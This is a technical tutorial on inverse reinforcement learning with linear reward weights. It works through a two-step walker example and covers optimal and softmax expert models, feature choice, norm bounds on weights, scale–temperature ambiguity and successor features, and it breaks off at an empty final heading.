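# Inverse reinforcement learning with linear rewards: recovering an expert's reward weights from demonstrations

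## Inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a number that scores each step, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total reward. In the inverse problem, we observe someone who already behaves competently, such as a driver, and try to find the reward that would explain their behaviour. The most studied version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as speed and distance from the kerb, so only a short list of weights has to be estimated.

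Stuart Russell posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Andrew Ng and Russell then stated it formally and gave three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Economists had already arrived independently at much the same problem, under the name dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust recount in their survey of the two fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

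### The decision process

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, a model of choices made in sequence. For example, a walker might have two steps to cross open country.

A *state* is the situation the walker is in, which can be at the start, in the mud or on the road. An *action* is a choice available in a state; at the start, the actions are "short cut" and "long way". The *transition probabilities* p(s'|s,a) give the chance that state s' comes next after action a in state s. Here the short cut always leads to the mud and the long way always leads to the road, but in general an action can have several possible outcomes. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the walker got there. The *reward* r(s,a) is the score for taking action a in state s. The *horizon* is the number of steps before the process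 ends, which is two here, though some processes never end. The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its full value. The walker has γ = 1, so later rewards are not discounted.

The rewards in the example come from two features φ(s,a), known numbers that measure each action's progress and hazard. The true weights are w∗ = (0.7, −0.3), so each unit of progress adds 0.7 to the walker's reward and each unit of hazard subtracts 0.3.

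| State | Action | Features (progress, hazard) | Reward | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | short cut | (1, 0.5) | 0.55 | mud |
| Start | long way | (0.5, 0) | 0.35 | road |
| Mud | push on | (1, 1) | 0.40 | end |
| Mud | stop | (0, 0) | 0 | end |
| Road | continue | (0.5, 0) | 0.35 | end |

A *trajectory* is one complete path of states and actions, and its *return* is the total reward along it, discounted if γ is below 1. The walker can choose from three trajectories.

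| Trajectory | Feature total | Return |
|---|---|---|
| cut-push | (2, 1.5) | 0.95 |
| cut-stop | (1, 0.5) | 0.55 |
| long-continue | (1, 0) | 0.70 |

A *policy* π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, for instance "take the short cut, then toss a coin to decide whether to push on or stop". With a finite horizon, the policy may also depend on how many steps remain, as in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022). The walker can reach each state at only one point in the journey, so here the policy can depend on the state alone.

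The *action value* Q^π(s,a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following π from then on. It obeys a recursion, the reward now plus the average value of whatever comes next:

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) Σ_a' π(a'|s') Q^π(s',a')

Under the coin-tossing policy, the short cut has value 0.55 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.75, slightly more than the long way's 0.70. If the walker always stops in the mud, the short cut's value drops to 0.55 and the long way becomes the better first step. The two routes are equally good for a walker who pushes on 37.5% of the time. An action's value depends on the policy that follows it, which is the main reason why inferring a reward from someone's choices requires more than looking at each choice separately.

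### The inverse problem

One input to inverse reinforcement learning is the decision process without its reward, so the table of actions loses its reward column and the true weights are unknown. Abbeel and Ng (2004) introduced the notation MDP\R for such a process in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The other input is a set of demonstrations, N trajectories that an expert produced by following some policy π_E. The output is a reward that explains them. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses this form, with known transitions, a set of expert trajectories and an unknown reward w·φ(s,a) that is linear in the features. In the example, an analyst would have the map, the features and a log of the routes the walker took on various days, and would try to recover the weights (0.7, −0.3).

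An expert's behaviour can be given as a complete policy or as a finite set of trajectories. Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms start from the complete policy, and the third starts from trajectories, which they call the more realistic case. Even infinitely many trajectories reveal the policy only in states the expert visits. Knowing the transition function is also a substantial assumption, because Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a slightly wrong discount or transition function can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. Several rewards usually fit the same behaviour, including the reward that is zero everywhere.

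### Why infer the reward at all

*Behavioural cloning* is a simpler alternative. It treats the demonstrations as examples of the right action in each state and trains a model to predict that action, without assuming that the expert is pursuing a goal. This may well be enough if the aim is only to reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same environment.

Abbeel and Ng use highway driving to argue for learning the expert's reward. A driver balances following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Although Abbeel and Ng could both drive, they did not believe they could write down the weights. They report that, in practice, engineers adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Replaying an expert's path would not work either, because the traffic is different every time. Abbeel and Ng call the reward "the most succinct, robust,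 and transferable definition of the task", a phrase that much of the later literature repeats.

Transferability matters because even a change in how noisy the transitions are is likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward carries over, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Suppose that rain deepens the walker's mud, so that pushing on gains only 0.2 of progress for the same hazard and its reward falls from 0.40 to −0.16. Anyone who has the weights can work out that the best route is now the long way, worth 0.70, while a clone of the old behaviour still goes through the mud and collects 0.39.

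Economists want to know preferences for the same reason. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars very heavily and with too little variation for past data to show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how the same people would behave under other rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could leave most Danes better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Rawat and Rust also describe a model of route preferences for Google Maps, with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips. It improved overall route quality by 16 to 24%, and its developers believe it is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning.

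Others want the reward because it explains the expert's behaviour. The second use that Ng and Russell name, after learning a skill from an expert, is finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. A McGill University lecture gives foraging bees and singing birds as examples. The same question arises about a person whose preferences an assistant is supposed to serve, or about an automated system whose owner wants to check its objective. A clone is of little help here, since it reproduces the actions without explaining their purpose. Skalse and Abate point out that a false account of the expert's preferences is harmless for imitation as long as it yields the right behaviour, whereas understanding an agent's motives requires a true account.

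Transfer is closer to the second standard than the enthusiasm for it might suggest. In the argument about rain and mud, we assumed that the analyst had the walker's actual weights. Skalse and Abate proved that, for the usual models of an expert, the ambiguity in the inferred reward is harmless in the environment that produced the data, but good results can't be guaranteed in a new one. Some recent work responds by changing what the analyst observes. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner chooses the transition probabilities under which it observes the expert, so it sees how the expert acts on the same reward in several settings.

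### The optimal expert and the softmax expert

Behaviour carries information about a reward only if some rule connects the two. Skalse and Abate call this rule the behavioural model, and two such models matter most for linear rewards.

An *optimal expert* always takes an action of highest value, on the understanding that all later choices will be the best ones too. The values therefore satisfy

Q∗(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) max_a' Q∗(s',a')

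and where two actions tie, the expert may split between them in any proportion. For the walker, pushing on (0.40) beats stopping (0), which makes the short cut worth 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.95 against 0.70. An optimal walker produces cut-push every single day.

People make mistakes, and the model does not allow for them. Suppose the walker's log contains all three trajectories, two of them only once each. An optimal expert would take all three only if they had equal returns. Equal returns for cut-stop and long-continue force the weight on hazard to be zero, and equality with cut-push then forces the weight on progress to be zero as well. Two unusual days are therefore enough to make both weights zero, even if the log also contains a thousand ordinary days.

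A *softmax expert* takes better actions more often, without ever ruling out the worse ones:

π_E(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Σ_a' exp(Q(s,a')/β)

The temperature β > 0 sets how random the expert is. The Q in this formula is the *entropy-regularised* action value. It belongs to an expert who maximises expected return plus a bonus of β times the entropy of the policy at each step, where entropy is a measure of randomness that is zero for a certain choice and largest for an even split. This Q satisfies the same recursion as before with a smoothed maximum in place of the hard one:

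Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) β log Σ_a' exp(Q(s',a')/β)

With β = 1, the walker in the mud gives pushing on a weight of exp(0.40) = 1.49 and stopping a weight of exp(0) = 1, and so pushes on 60% of the time. The mud's value is log 2.49 = 0.91, well above the 0.40 of its best action, because having two options adds an entropy bonus. The road has only one option and so gets no bonus. The short cut therefore has a value of 1.46, against 0.70 for the long way, and the walker takes it 68% of the time. Over many days, the walker would follow cut-push on 41% of them, long-continue on 32% and cut-stop on 27%. At β = 0.1 the shares are 91%, 7% and 2%, and as β goes to zero the softmax expert approaches the optimal one.

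Gleave and Toyer interpret the randomness as mistakes. This gives every set of demonstrations a positive probability, which matters because people often fall short of the optimum in complex tasks. In the economists' interpretation, described by Rawat and Rust, the decision-maker makes no mistakes. Each day brings small extra rewards and penalties that the analyst cannot see, and the decision-maker picks the best action given all of them. If these hidden shocks follow an extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities take exactly the softmax form. The analyst therefore cannot tell from the data alone whether a walker sometimes makes mistakes or always chooses the best action for reasons that are hidden.

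A similar model, the Boltzmann-rational expert, applies the softmax formula to the optimal values Q∗. At β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational walker would compare 0.95 with 0.70 and take the short cut only 56% of the time, so the two models are not interchangeable, even with identical weights and temperature. Notation also varies. Skalse and Abate write α for the temperature of the entropy-regularised expert, Rawat and Rust write σ and use β for the discount, and some other works use the inverse of the temperature.

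Neither model describes human choice accurately. Skalse and Abate note that human data differ observably from the data such models generate, and they expect some mismatch to remain however much researchers refine the models.

### Matching the behaviour and finding the weights

Suppose an analyst watches the optimal walker and infers the weights (1, 0), which reward progress and ignore hazard. The three returns become 2, 1 and 1, so cut-push still has the highest return, and the analyst's imitation is perfect on every day of the log. When it rains, the route through the deep mud still has the highest return under (1, 0), at 1.2 against 1, so the imitator takes it and gets 0.39, the same as the clone. The walker would have gone round and got 0.70.

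Abbeel and Ng acknowledged that their method performs nearly as well as the expert on the expert's unknown reward but may never recover that reward. We can therefore ask two separate questions about a set of demonstrations: can an imitator match the expert's behaviour, or at least do as well under the expert's reward, and can an analyst find the reward weights?

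## The reward as a weighted sum of features with bounded weights

Both questions concern the same short list of numbers, the weights w in

r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + … + w_dφ_d(s,a)

Here d is the number of features. A weight means little without the units of its feature. If the analyst scored hazard from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the walker's weight on it would change from −0.3 to −0.03, even though the walker's preferences had not changed.

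Two weights are easier to interpret together, as the rate at which one feature trades off against the other. At the walker's weights, one unit of progress makes up for at most 0.7/0.3 ≈ 2.33 units of hazard. Going through the mud instead of round it gains one unit of progress and adds 1.5 units of hazard, which is within that limit, so the walker goes through. In the rain, the same hazard gains only 0.2 units of progress, or 7.5 units of hazard per unit of progress, so the walker goes round.

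We can read published weights in the same way. In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, and their algorithm found weights that reproduced each style. For the "nice" style, which avoids collisions and prefers the right-hand lane, the weights included −0.0767 for a collision, 0.0318 for the right lane and 0.0078 for the middle lane. The simulator ran at ten steps a second, so, other things being equal, a tenth of a second in a collision cancels the benefit of spending about a third of a second in the right lane instead of the middle one. No careful driver would accept that trade-off. The weights have sensible signs and reproduced the style, but this does not guarantee that they are correct.

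### What a weighted sum can express

The reward is linear in its weights, but the features can be any functions of the state and action. The linear form therefore does not limit expressiveness, as Brown and Niekum (2017) note in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For example, if doubling the hazard makes it four times as bad for the walker, the analyst can add hazard squared as a third feature, and the reward is still a weighted sum.

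At the extreme, the analyst can give every state-action pair its own feature, which equals 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. The weights are then the rewards. For the walker's five state-action pairs they would be (0.55, 0.35, 0.40, 0, 0.35), and any other table of five rewards could be represented the same way. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses the same construction to show that its linear model includes every problem with finitely many states and actions. Both approaches date back to the formal problem's introduction in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which covers a table of rewards for finite sets of states and a weighted sum for state spaces that may be infinite.

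A fully general reward is hard to learn because each pair needs its own weight and the reward in one place doesn't constrain the reward in another. Abbeel and Ng ran an experiment on a grid of 128 by 128 squares, which they grouped into 64 blocks. They used one indicator per block, so they had 64 weights to find instead of 16,384. The algorithm needed even fewer demonstrations when they also specified which blocks carried any reward.

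A short list of features reduces the data needed by limiting which rewards are possible. With only progress and hazard as features, stopping in the mud must have zero reward, and the two stages of the long way must have equal rewards. The reward for the short cut must equal the reward for the long way plus half the reward for pushing on. No choice of weights can represent a walker who enjoys the view on the second stage of the long way, because the list has no feature for the view.

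With some features, the only linear reward that makes the expert optimal is zero everywhere. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) proved this in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* for linear MDPs, which are decision processes whose transition probabilities and rewards are both linear in the features. It happens when, at every step, no hyperplane separates the feature vectors of the actions the expert chooses from those of the actions the expert passes over in the same states. An analyst with the wrong features may therefore find no informative reward, even for an expert who never makes a mistake.

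### Hand-made features and learned features

In most of the early work, people specified the features by hand. Abbeel and Ng used fifteen for the driving experiment. Five indicated which of the three lanes the car was in or, if it was off the road, on which side. The other ten indicated the distance to the nearest car in the same lane, rounded to whole car lengths, with zero meaning a collision. Speed was not a feature because the car always travelled at 25 metres per second.

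Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a more systematic way to make such a list. The designer starts with the objectives that come to mind, such as avoiding traffic, and keeps asking why each one matters until only fundamental objectives remain, such as saving time. The designer then chooses measurable quantities to stand in for each fundamental objective, such as trip length in seconds. Since many candidates will be redundant, an algorithm uses a graph of which quantities cause which others to pick the cheapest set that accounts for them all. This step requires knowing the causal graph, which may be as hard to write down as the reward.

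Learned features come from a model already trained for another purpose. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, apply the linear reward to language models. A state is a prompt, an action is a response, and φ is a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. The weights w form a new last layer that turns the model's internal representation of a response into a score. They mainly analyze learning from people's rankings of responses, but extend the analysis to inverse reinforcement learning. They hold φ fixed to keep the theory simple, whereas the developers of InstructGPT, the OpenAI language model they take as their example, kept training φ together with the weights.

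Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the features be either "hand-designed reward terms or pretrained representations". The mathematics is the same for both, but the interpretation of the weights differs. If we replace φ by Aφ, where A is any invertible matrix, the weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw give exactly the same rewards. With features such as progress and hazard, we have a reason to prefer one set of axes and can read each weight as the value of one more unit of that feature. The coordinates inside a language model usually have no such names, so we learn very little about what people want from a single weight on one of them.

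### Why researchers keep the reward linear

Shi and Knox give several reasons for using a weighted sum, even though indicators can express everything and neural networks can learn rewards of any shape. From *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* they take the arguments that linearity is needed to keep the computation feasible, that it is generally sufficient, and that any nonlinearity can go into the features. They add that a linear reward is easier to interpret. It also permits *successor features*, which store the expected future total of each feature under a policy, so that anyone can re-evaluate the policy under new weights without running it again.

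Their own method also needs linearity for a geometric reason. If someone prefers cut-push, with feature total (2, 1.5), to long-continue, with (1, 0), then w·(1, 1.5) ≥ 0. This inequality cuts the space of weights in half along a flat surface through the origin. Each further preference makes another cut, and the remaining region is always convex, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Standard methods can then choose each question to cut that region nearly in half, and the number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of features. With a nonlinear reward, the surfaces would be curved and the guarantee on the number of questions would fail.

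I find the geometric and computational arguments more convincing than the claim that linear rewards are sufficient. A weighted sum keeps the trade-off between two features the same at every level of both. Adding features such as hazard squared can fix this, but then the designer has to know the shape of the nonlinearity in advance. Abbeel and Ng themselves listed automatic feature construction and rewards that are nonlinear in the features as important open problems.

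### The range of the reward

Many results about linear rewards assume bounds on the sizes of w and φ, which keep the reward within a known range. These sizes can be measured with different norms. The 1-norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The 2-norm ‖w‖₂ is the ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares. The ∞-norm ‖w‖_∞ is the largest absolute value. The first two are cases of the p-norm, ‖w‖_p = (Σ|w_i|^p)^(1/p), and the ∞-norm is its limit as p grows.

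Hölder's inequality connects these sizes to the reward:

|w·φ| ≤ ‖w‖_p ‖φ‖_q whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1

For p = 1 and q = ∞, the reward is at most Σ|w_i||φ_i| in absolute value, and replacing every |φ_i| by the largest of them gives the bound ‖w‖₁‖φ‖_∞. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, we divide the absolute values of the entries by the vectors' norms to get a_i = |w_i|/‖w‖_p and b_i = |φ_i|/‖φ‖_q. Young's inequality gives a_ib_i ≤ a_i^p/p + b_i^q/q. Summing over i gives Σa_ib_i ≤ 1/p + 1/q = 1, and multiplying by the two norms gives Σ|w_i||φ_i| ≤ ‖w‖_p‖φ‖_q. The case p = q = 2 is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

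The walker's true weights have a 1-norm of 1 and a 2-norm of 0.76. The largest of the five feature vectors is (1, 1), for pushing on through the mud, with an ∞-norm of 1 and a 2-norm of 1.41. Pairing the 1-norm with the ∞-norm bounds the reward by 1, and pairing the two 2-norms bounds it by 1.08. The largest actual reward is 0.55. Both bounds are loose because they ignore signs. Progress and hazard are never negative, so the two terms of the walker's reward never have the same sign. If each feature can take any value from 0 to 1, the rewards under these weights range from −0.3 to 0.7.

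Each norm on the weights has exactly one dual norm, which gives the tightest bound on how much two behaviours' returns can differ, given the difference in their feature totals. Abbeel and Ng bounded the gap in returns by the 2-norm of the feature difference. Brown and Niekum tightened this bound for weights satisfying ‖w‖₁ = 1. The worst case then puts all the weight on the feature that differs most, so the bound is the ∞-norm of the difference, which is never larger than the 2-norm. Cut-push and long-continue differ by (1, 1.5), so the 2-norm bound is 1.80 and the ∞-norm bound is 1.5. The gap under the walker's true weights is only 0.25.

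### Norm conventions, and one mismatch

The limits differ between papers, so the same symbols can describe rewards of very different sizes. The last column gives the best bound that the limits alone imply.

| Limit on the features | Limit on the weights | Bound on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| every entry in [0, 1] | ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1 | 1 |
| ‖φ‖₂ ≤ 1 | ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 | 1 |
| ‖φ‖₂ ≤ L | ‖w‖₂ ≤ B | LB |
| ‖φ‖₂ ≤ 1 | ‖w‖₂ ≤ √d | √d |
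| every entry in [0, 1] | ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 | √d |

Abbeel and Ng assume features between 0 and 1 and true weights with a 1-norm of at most 1, "to ensure that the rewards are bounded by 1". Papers on reinforcement learning theory often limit the 2-norm of the features to 1. *Stabilizing Q-learning with Linear Architectures for Provably Efficient Learning* (2022), for example, combines this limit with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound every linear function of the features. Zhu and colleagues use general limits, L for the features and B for the weights. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does the same with B_φ and B_θ, and assumes that the learner knows both.

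Zhu and colleagues also require the weights to add up to zero. If the features always sum to the same number, as a full set of indicators does, adding a constant to every weight changes every option's reward by the same amount. Softmax choice probabilities then stay the same, so the extra condition is used to choose which version of the weights to report. Copying the condition without checking the features would be a mistake. The walker's features have no constant sum, and the true weights add up to 0.4, so the condition would exclude them.

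Indicator features explain the √d limit on the length of the weight vector in linear MDPs. Each indicator vector has length 1, and the weights are the rewards themselves. If all d rewards equal 1, the weight vector has length √d, so any smaller limit would exclude this table of rewards. Jin and colleagues bound the reward separately, by assuming that it lies between 0 and 1. Lazzati and colleagues use the same √d limit and also bound the reward separately, between −1 and 1.

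The last row of the table combines a bound on the 2-norm of the weights with a bound on the ∞-norm of the features. These norms are not dual to each other, so the reward can exceed 1 even when both norms are at most 1. For example, if w = (0.707, 0.707), which has length 1, and φ = (1, 1), the feature vector for pushing on through the mud, the reward is 1.41. The bound on the reward rises to 3.87 with the fifteen features of the driving experiment and to 8 with the 64 blocks of the grid.

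In a footnote in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) take features in [0, 1]^d and assume ‖w∗‖₂ ≤ 1 to keep rewards within 1, but this works only when d = 1. The error matters little for the guarantee they derive, which uses the limit on the 2-norm of the weights but not the bound on the reward. It would matter for a method that needs rewards within 1. Limiting the 1-norm of the weights to 1 or dividing the features by √d would fix it.

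Abbeel and Ng also use both norms, but deliberately. They assume that the true weights satisfy ‖w∗‖₁ ≤ 1, while their algorithm searches over all w with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1. Since the 2-norm of a vector never exceeds its 1-norm, the search covers every set of weights that the assumption allows, and the guarantee still holds. However, the search requires a quadratic program, where a limit on the 1-norm would have given a simpler linear one, and the weights tried during the search can have a 1-norm above 1. The six weights they printed for the driving style that keeps to the middle lane and ignores all other cars have a 1-norm of 1.63 and a 2-norm just under 1.

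### From rewards to returns

If the reward at each step is at most R in absolute value, the return over T steps is at most TR in absolute value. If the process never ends and the discount γ is below 1, the bound is R(1 + γ + γ² + …) = R/(1 − γ). Abbeel and Ng used γ = 0.99 in their grid experiment, so a return there could be as large as 100R. Similarly, if each feature lies between 0 and 1 at every step, its expected discounted total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ).

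Multiplying a per-step bound by T can give a loose bound on the return. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour instead limit the sum of the features over all remaining steps, then bound the return by the product of that limit and the limit on the weights. Among the walker's trajectories, the feature total with the largest 2-norm is (2, 1.5). Its norm is 2.5, slightly below the 2.83 that comes from doubling the largest single-step norm. The difference matters much more when a feature is active only once in a long journey, such as an indicator for arriving, because its sum is 1 however long the journey takes.

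The values that determine a softmax expert's choices can exceed these bounds because they include the entropy bonus. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives their limit with discounting as (R + β log A)/(1 − γ), where A is the number of actions. For the walker with β = 1, the entropy-regularised value of the start is 1.85, although no route has a return above 0.95.

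### What a bound on the weights does

An optimal expert behaves identically under the weights (0.7, −0.3) and (7, −3), because multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which action is best. Demonstrations therefore can't reveal the scale of the reward, so a limit on the norm of the weights sets it by convention.

Some algorithms would fail without a bound on the weights. Abbeel and Ng look for weights under which the expert outperforms every other policy found so far by the largest possible margin. Under the walker's true weights, cut-push scores 0.25 higher than long-continue; under weights ten times as large, it scores 2.5 higher. With no limit on w, the algorithm could make any positive margin arbitrarily large by scaling up the weights, without learning anything. Brown and Niekum face the same problem when they estimate how much worse an imitator is than the best policy, because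 rescaling the weights can turn a positive loss into any other positive number.

A bound also guarantees that a best fit exists. Suppose the walker's log contains only cut-push, and the analyst fits a softmax expert with β = 1. The true weights give cut-push a probability of 41%, weights ten times as large give it 91%, and still larger weights bring it closer to 100%. Scaling up the weights always improves the fit, so no weights fit best. With a bound, the set of all w with ‖w‖ ≤ B is compact, which here means that it is finite in size and includes its boundary, so any continuous measure of fit reaches its best value somewhere in the set. The choice of B matters because it affects the constants in some guarantees about sample size.

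When the expert is optimal, the bound does not rule out the most obvious alternatives to the true weights. The ball ‖w‖ ≤ 1 contains w = 0, under which every policy is optimal, and every scaled-down copy of the true weights, which has the same optimal policies. Gammelli and colleagues warn that when the expert is suboptimal, the margin-maximising step can return w = 0 with a margin of 0.

Requiring ‖w‖ = 1 instead removes both the zero vector and the shorter copies. Brown and Niekum use the 1-norm and observe that this excludes only the all-zero reward, since any other reward can be rescaled to fit. Shi and Knox use the 2-norm. Only the direction of w matters to them, so with n weights there are n − 1 unknowns. The walker's weights are (0.7, −0.3) under the 1-norm and (0.92, −0.39) under the 2-norm, so readers can safely compare only the ratios between weights across papers.

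The requirement complicates the search in practice, because the surface of a ball is not convex. The point halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), whose length is 0.71 rather than 1. Shi and Knox therefore search a solid cube and rescale the answer afterwards. Their default cube contains only positive weights, because they assume the designer has defined every feature so that more is better. The walker's analyst would have to replace hazard with safety or use the larger cube they recommend for negative weights.

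Fixing the norm does not make the weights unique either. The mistaken weights (1, 0) have norm 1 in every convention and still fit the optimal walker's log perfectly.

### Scale and temperature

A softmax expert's behavior depends on the size of the reward. If the weights are zero, the walker takes each of the three routes equally often, so zero weights no longer explain every log. Raising the temperature has the same effect on the walker's choices as shrinking the weights.

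To see why, multiply both w and β by a positive number c. If Q solves the original recursion, then cQ solves the new one:

c r(s,a) + γ Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) cβ log Σ_a' exp(cQ(s',a')/(cβ)) = cQ(s,a)

Multiplying both w and β by c also multiplies Q by c, because the c's inside the exponential cancel and a factor of c comes out of everything else. The expert's choices depend only on Q/β, so they do not change. For example, weights of (0.7, −0.3) with β = 1 produce the same mix of routes as weights of (7, −3) with β = 10. We can therefore recover at most the ratio w/β from demonstrations, and cannot tell whether a walker has strong preferences but chooses carelessly or has weak preferences but chooses carefully.

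*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018) explains that assuming a larger reward places more confidence in the expert, even though the task and its best solution stay the same. Choosing the temperature is not straightforward because the softmax model has no reference level for the expert's uncertainty across different situations.

Separating the scale of the weights from the temperature requires information from outside the demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes a known temperature, and if that temperature is wrong, its guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. Zhu and colleagues leave the temperature out of their model, which is equivalent to setting it to 1 and treating w/β as the weights. *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making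 models with linear objective functions* (2015) includes a model for the reverse case, where the values of the options are known and the temperature is estimated from the data. An analyst who knows neither can fix the norm of w and then solve for the temperature. For example, if the data give w/β = (1.4, −0.6), then ‖w‖₁ = 1 implies w = (0.7, −0.3) and β = 0.5. If the temperature is actually known, fixing the norm would be a mistake, because the length of w can then be estimated from the data.

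Combining a wrong temperature with a tight bound is worse than either alone. Suppose that the walker's temperature is 0.1, so the walker takes cut-push on 91% of days, and that the analyst assumes β = 1 and ‖w‖₁ ≤ 1. Matching the walker's behaviour at β = 1 would take weights of (7, −3), far outside the bound. Within the bound, the weights that make an unlimited log most probable are (0, 1), which give progress no weight and reward hazard. Cut-push is the most hazardous route, so rewarding hazard is the most effective way to raise its probability within the bound, but the analyst's model still predicts it on only 63% of days. With a bound of 10 and the same wrong temperature, the analyst would have found (7, −3), which has the right signs and the right rate of exchange.

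## How action values become linear

The reward is assumed to be linear in the reward weights w, but an expert chooses actions by their values, which also include later rewards. People often call these action values linear too, in either of two senses. For a fixed policy, the action value is linear in w, with features that depend on the policy. In a special class of decision processes, it is also linear in the original features φ(s,a), but the coefficients are not the reward weights. An analyst who confuses the two senses can report the wrong weights even after finding every action value exactly.

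### A fixed policy is linear in the weights

Fix any policy π, and write φ₀, φ₁, φ₂ and so on for the features at each step after the walker takes action a in state s. Then

Q^π(s,a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

= E[w·φ₀ + γ w·φ₁ + γ² w·φ₂ + …]

= E[w·(φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …)]

= w·E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

= w·ψ^π(s,a)

The first line is the definition of the action value, and the second substitutes the linear reward. We can then take w outside the sum because the weights are the same at every step, and outside the expectation because they are not random. This leaves ψ^π(s,a), the feature expectations after taking a in s. The argument holds for any transitions and any policy.

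The feature expectations obey the same recursion as Q^π, with the feature vector in place of the reward:

ψ^π(s,a) = φ(s,a) + γ Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) Σ_a' π(a'|s') ψ^π(s',a')

The optimal walker pushes on through the mud. The short cut has features (1, 0.5) and pushing on adds (1, 1), so ψ(start, short cut) = (2, 1.5). The two stages of the long way add up to ψ(start, long way) = (1, 0). Multiplying by the true weights gives 2 × 0.7 − 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.95 for the short cut and 0.70 for the long way, the same values as before. For the walker who tosses a coin in the mud, ψ(start, short cut) = (1, 0.5) + ½ × (1, 1) = (1.5, 1), so the short cut has a value of 0.75.

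Abbeel and Ng derived the same result for a whole policy. Averaging ψ^π over the first state and action gives μ(π), and the policy's expected return is w·μ(π). Klein, Geist and colleagues state the result for action values in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* and observe that Q^π has the same parameter vector as the reward. They add that each component of ψ^π is an action value. For example, the 2 in (2, 1.5) is the short cut's value if the reward is progress alone, with a weight of 1. Any method that estimates action values can therefore estimate feature expectations, one feature at a time. If the transitions are known, most of the computation goes into inverting a matrix with one row per state. All the features share this inverse, so finding their expectations takes about as much computation as evaluating one policy.

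Estimating ψ from demonstrations alone is harder. The optimal walker's log contains only cut-push, so it shows the feature total that follows the short cut but not the one that follows the long way. When no other data exist, Klein and colleagues suggest treating an action the expert never took as a one-step delay before the expert's usual action, so that its feature expectations are γ times those of the usual action. They warn that their guarantees do not cover this heuristic, although it worked in their driving simulator. It would not help with the walker because, with γ = 1, both first steps would get the features (2, 1.5), and no weights could then explain why the walker prefers one to the other.

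### Successor features

The vector ψ^π consists of the successor features that Shi and Knox count among the advantages of a linear reward. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues named them in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), after Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which predicts how often each state will occur under a fixed policy. With one indicator feature per state-action pair, ψ^π is a discounted count of future visits to each pair, which is almost the same as Dayan's representation. Barreto and colleagues note that Ng and Russell's paper on inverse reinforcement learning had already used a similar representation of value.

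Their purpose was the reverse of ours. They wanted an agent that could cope when the reward changes but the environment stays the same. Such an agent can keep ψ^π and replace w. If the environment changes instead, as when rain deepens the mud, the agent keeps w and recomputes ψ^π.

Suppose an agent has stored the successor features of two policies. Both take the short cut, but one then continues and the other stops. The weights then change to (0.2, −0.3), so progress matters much less. The policy that continues is now worth −0.05 and the one that stops is worth 0.05. Both sets of successor features also include an entry for starting with the long way, (1, 0), which is now worth 0.20. An agent that picks the action with the highest value under any stored policy therefore takes the long way and does better than either stored policy. Barreto and colleagues call this *generalised policy improvement*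 and prove that the result is never worse than the best stored policy, apart from an allowance for errors in the stored values.

In a test of the method, an agent collected objects from three classes on its way to a goal in a simulated four-room building. Each of the 250 tasks lasted 20,000 steps and gave the classes new values. The method's average return was more than twice that of an earlier method for reusing policies, which had roughly doubled the return of ordinary Q-learning.

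### The best policy changes with the weights

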